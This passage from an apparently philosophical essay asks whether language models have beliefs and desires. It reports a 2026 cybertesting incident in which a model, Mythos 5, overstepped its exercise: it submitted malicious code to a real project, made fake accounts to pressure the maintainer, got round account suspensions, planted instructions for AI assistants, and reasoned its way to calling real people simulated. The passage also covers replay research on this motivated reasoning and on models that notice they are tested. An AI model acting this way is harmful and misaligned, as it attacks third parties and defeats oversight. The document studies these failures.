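A sceptic can accept all this behaviour but point out that models are trained on text written by people with beliefs and desires. A program that had learned only to continue such text would also write "I think it will rain" and "I'd like to help". If these sentences are about equally probable whether or not the model thinks or wants anything, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and they are hardly evidence. The alien that recoiled from the dungarees gave much better evidence, because it hadn't learned its reactions by predicting ours.

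Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe what chatbots do as role-play. The same model can write as a pirate in one conversation and an accountant in the next. The easiest way to predict the pirate's next line may be to ask what the pirate wants. But this doesn't show that the model wants the same thing, just as predicting a character in a play from the character's desires doesn't show that the script has desires.

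Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be the best way to predict text about it. A model continuing a physics textbook will do better if it has some internal grasp of physics, and the Othello model did develop a representation of the board. This is a good answer to the claim that models only repeat patterns of words, but it gives less support to the claim that they have desires. To write convincing pirates, a model has to keep track of what pirates want, but it can do so without wanting those things itself.

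The role-play argument becomes weaker when a model can act. If a coding agent deletes a file, the file is gone, whatever part the agent was playing. Brad behaved jealously because he was rehearsing a play, and he would have stopped if the theatre had cancelled it. A sceptic who says that a model is only playing a part should be able to say what, if anything, would make the model stop. Watching what the model does is more informative here than asking it what it wants, especially when its actions and answers conflict.

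### Replaying an attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise. The model had to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that restrict hacking in generally available models were off. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

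In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI discovered this on 28 July, after its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through an anonymity network. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

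The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. It may therefore have had an innocent desire to solve the exercise and a false belief that the maintainer was simulated. Or perhaps it would have attacked even a person it knew to be real. We can't tell from the attack alone which explanation is right, just as we couldn't tell from the umbrella alone whether the woman expected rain or strongly disliked getting wet.

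Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to separate the belief from the desire by replaying the incident. When the record of a task becomes too long for a model to take in, the model continues from a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets.

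In some runs from each edited summary, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions. In others, they stopped and asked it about the maintainer. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But its rate of attack did not fall, and with all 16 clarifications it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting attempts and preparations as well as completed attacks. A small tendency to hold back could have gone unnoticed in 25 runs. The chance of seeing 25 attacks in a row would be about 7 per cent if the model held back one time in ten, and 0.4 per cent if it held back one time in five.

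The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack. This made a large difference, though Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also tested other models. Six of the seven in their main comparison, including three from Anthropic besides Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models' answers clearly conflicted with their actions, so the other three would have seemed much more consistent on that question alone.

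Järviniemi and colleagues had much more control than Pfungst had with Hans. Unlike anyone studying a person, they could return the model to the same moment as often as they liked, change one part of the information it had, and question it without affecting the run in which it acted.

### What to withdraw and what to keep

The innocent explanation of the attack, that the model falsely believed the maintainer was simulated, is now much weaker. If that belief had driven the attack, attacks should have become rarer as the model's answers changed.

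We can't yet conclude that Mythos 5 knew a real person would suffer and didn't care. The main evidence that it knew is what it said when someone asked. By Schwitzgebel's conditions, a belief* should also show up whenever it bears on what the model is doing. Most models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning explicitly mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 may therefore be a borderline case, like people with Capgras delusion who call someone an impostor but go on living with him.

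Perhaps Mythos 5 accepted, for the purposes of the exercise, that the maintainer was simulated, but answered direct questions according to what it believed. This would explain why its answers and actions differed. It would be a strange kind of acceptance, though, because Mythos 5 took for granted the assumption that mattered most to somebody else's safety. The person with the ladder refuses to assume it is safe because a mistake would be serious.

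Its reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated were also bad. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of them for simulation. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026.

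In a further test, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of an attack, with all 16 clarifications in place. The further the attack went, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned during the attack, and judged that this evidence counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a connection in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training favoured reasoning that let the model finish its tasks. They admit that their evidence about the training is indirect.

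We can still say that Mythos 5 wanted to find the flag, at least in the asterisked sense of "want". After a website suspended two accounts that the model had opened with disposable email addresses, it opened a third with a different kind of address. It also tried sending emails, reporting a fake bug and hiding instructions for AI assistants. No single link between one kind of input and one kind of response explains all this, so the desire meets Bennett's unity condition. We can also still ascribe beliefs* about the email addresses to the model, because what it learned from the two suspensions changed what it did next.

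The replay does undermine the claim that Mythos 5 had a desire to avoid hurting people that outweighed its task. An observer who had only asked it about the attack might well have credited it with such a desire.

### The same restraint for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 other simulated exercises to see whether they would attack people who had nothing to do with the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it didn't.

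| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

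Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but it would be a mistake to ascribe the same desires to both. If their written reasoning is a good guide, GPT-5.5 might have attacked had it been easier. An observer could test this by removing the obstacles. The reasoning is weaker evidence than such a test, because it comes from the model under investigation and may not show what produced its behaviour.

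The low figures for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. These models much more often raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that recognises a test might hold back because it thinks attacking is wrong or because it thinks someone is watching, and its behaviour in the test would be the same either way.

GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite difficulty. In 89 per cent of its runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true in these simulations. Its attacks are therefore weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it took to be real. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replay for a similar reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of simulated results in only 9 per cent of its replay runs, so such suspicion probably doesn't explain why it kept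 attacking.

### Is a model a marionette?

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the goals of current agents come from their users. But a user typically chooses only the goal, unlike the Martian, who chose every movement of the body controlled from Mars. For example, UK AISI's testers asked Mythos 5 for a flag. They didn't tell it to create fake accounts, and they stopped the tests when they found out that it had. An employee also works towards goals that someone else has set, and how she pursues them can reveal a lot about what she believes and wants.

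It also doesn't matter that the computers running a chatbot may be hundreds of miles from the user, just as it didn't matter in Dennett's story that his brain was in Houston while his body was digging in Tulsa.

A model playing a character is a closer match for the conscientious Martian, who kept a record of an invented woman's beliefs and desires. In long tasks, the model's summary works rather like that record, because it contains most of the information the model has about its earlier work. The match is still imperfect. If someone had crossed out "she wants to stay dry" in the Martian's record, the body would have left its umbrella at home, but sixteen changes to Mythos 5's summary altered its answers and not its attack. Some of what drove the attack must therefore have been in the weights or in unchanged parts of the summary.

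The comparison with a marionette is strongest if the puppeteers are the people who wrote the training text. A model that expresses a fondness for rainy afternoons may be passing on what many people have written, as the Turk's arm passed on Schlumberger's moves. But none of those writers is responding to the conversation, so they can't be choosing the model's words as Schlumberger chose each move. Among the people in the earlier cases, they are perhaps most like the dead programmers of Block's machine.

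### Is it a lookup table?

A language model is far too small to be Block's table. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, while a complete table for exchanges of only 1,000 characters would need about 10^301 entries. So when a model gives sensible answers to questions that people choose freely, it must be doing something other than looking up a stored answer to each one.

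Models do memorise some of their training text, so a critic could say that they combine a small lookup table with shallow tricks. Goldstein and Levinstein reply with an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network to do clock addition, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first the network got every practice sum right and did badly on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the practice sums, it could do the new ones too. It had developed a general method, and it then lost the parts that stored the memorised answers. The same kind of training can therefore produce either memorising or calculating, so researchers have to check how a model answers a particular question.

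The table in McDermott's example had no single place where an engineer could change the judge's name from Pradeep to Fred. Goldstein and Levinstein report that changing a language model's inner representations changes what it writes. This is good evidence that models store and use information, which a complete table does not do, but it doesn't show that every fact a model can state is stored in its own place.

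A model does resemble the table in that its weights don't change after training, whatever anyone tells it. Grace Helton has argued that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence, so someone might conclude that models have none. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. Telling a model that Thursday's meeting has moved changes the activations behind many later answers, including where to park and when to leave, whereas the table has a separate entry for each of those answers.

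A language model retains what a user tells it in a conversation only until that conversation ends. If the user tells a colleague on Monday that a meeting has moved to another building, the colleague can still give the new location on Thursday. If the user tells the model instead and opens a new conversation on Thursday, it will direct him to the old building unless it can save notes between conversations.
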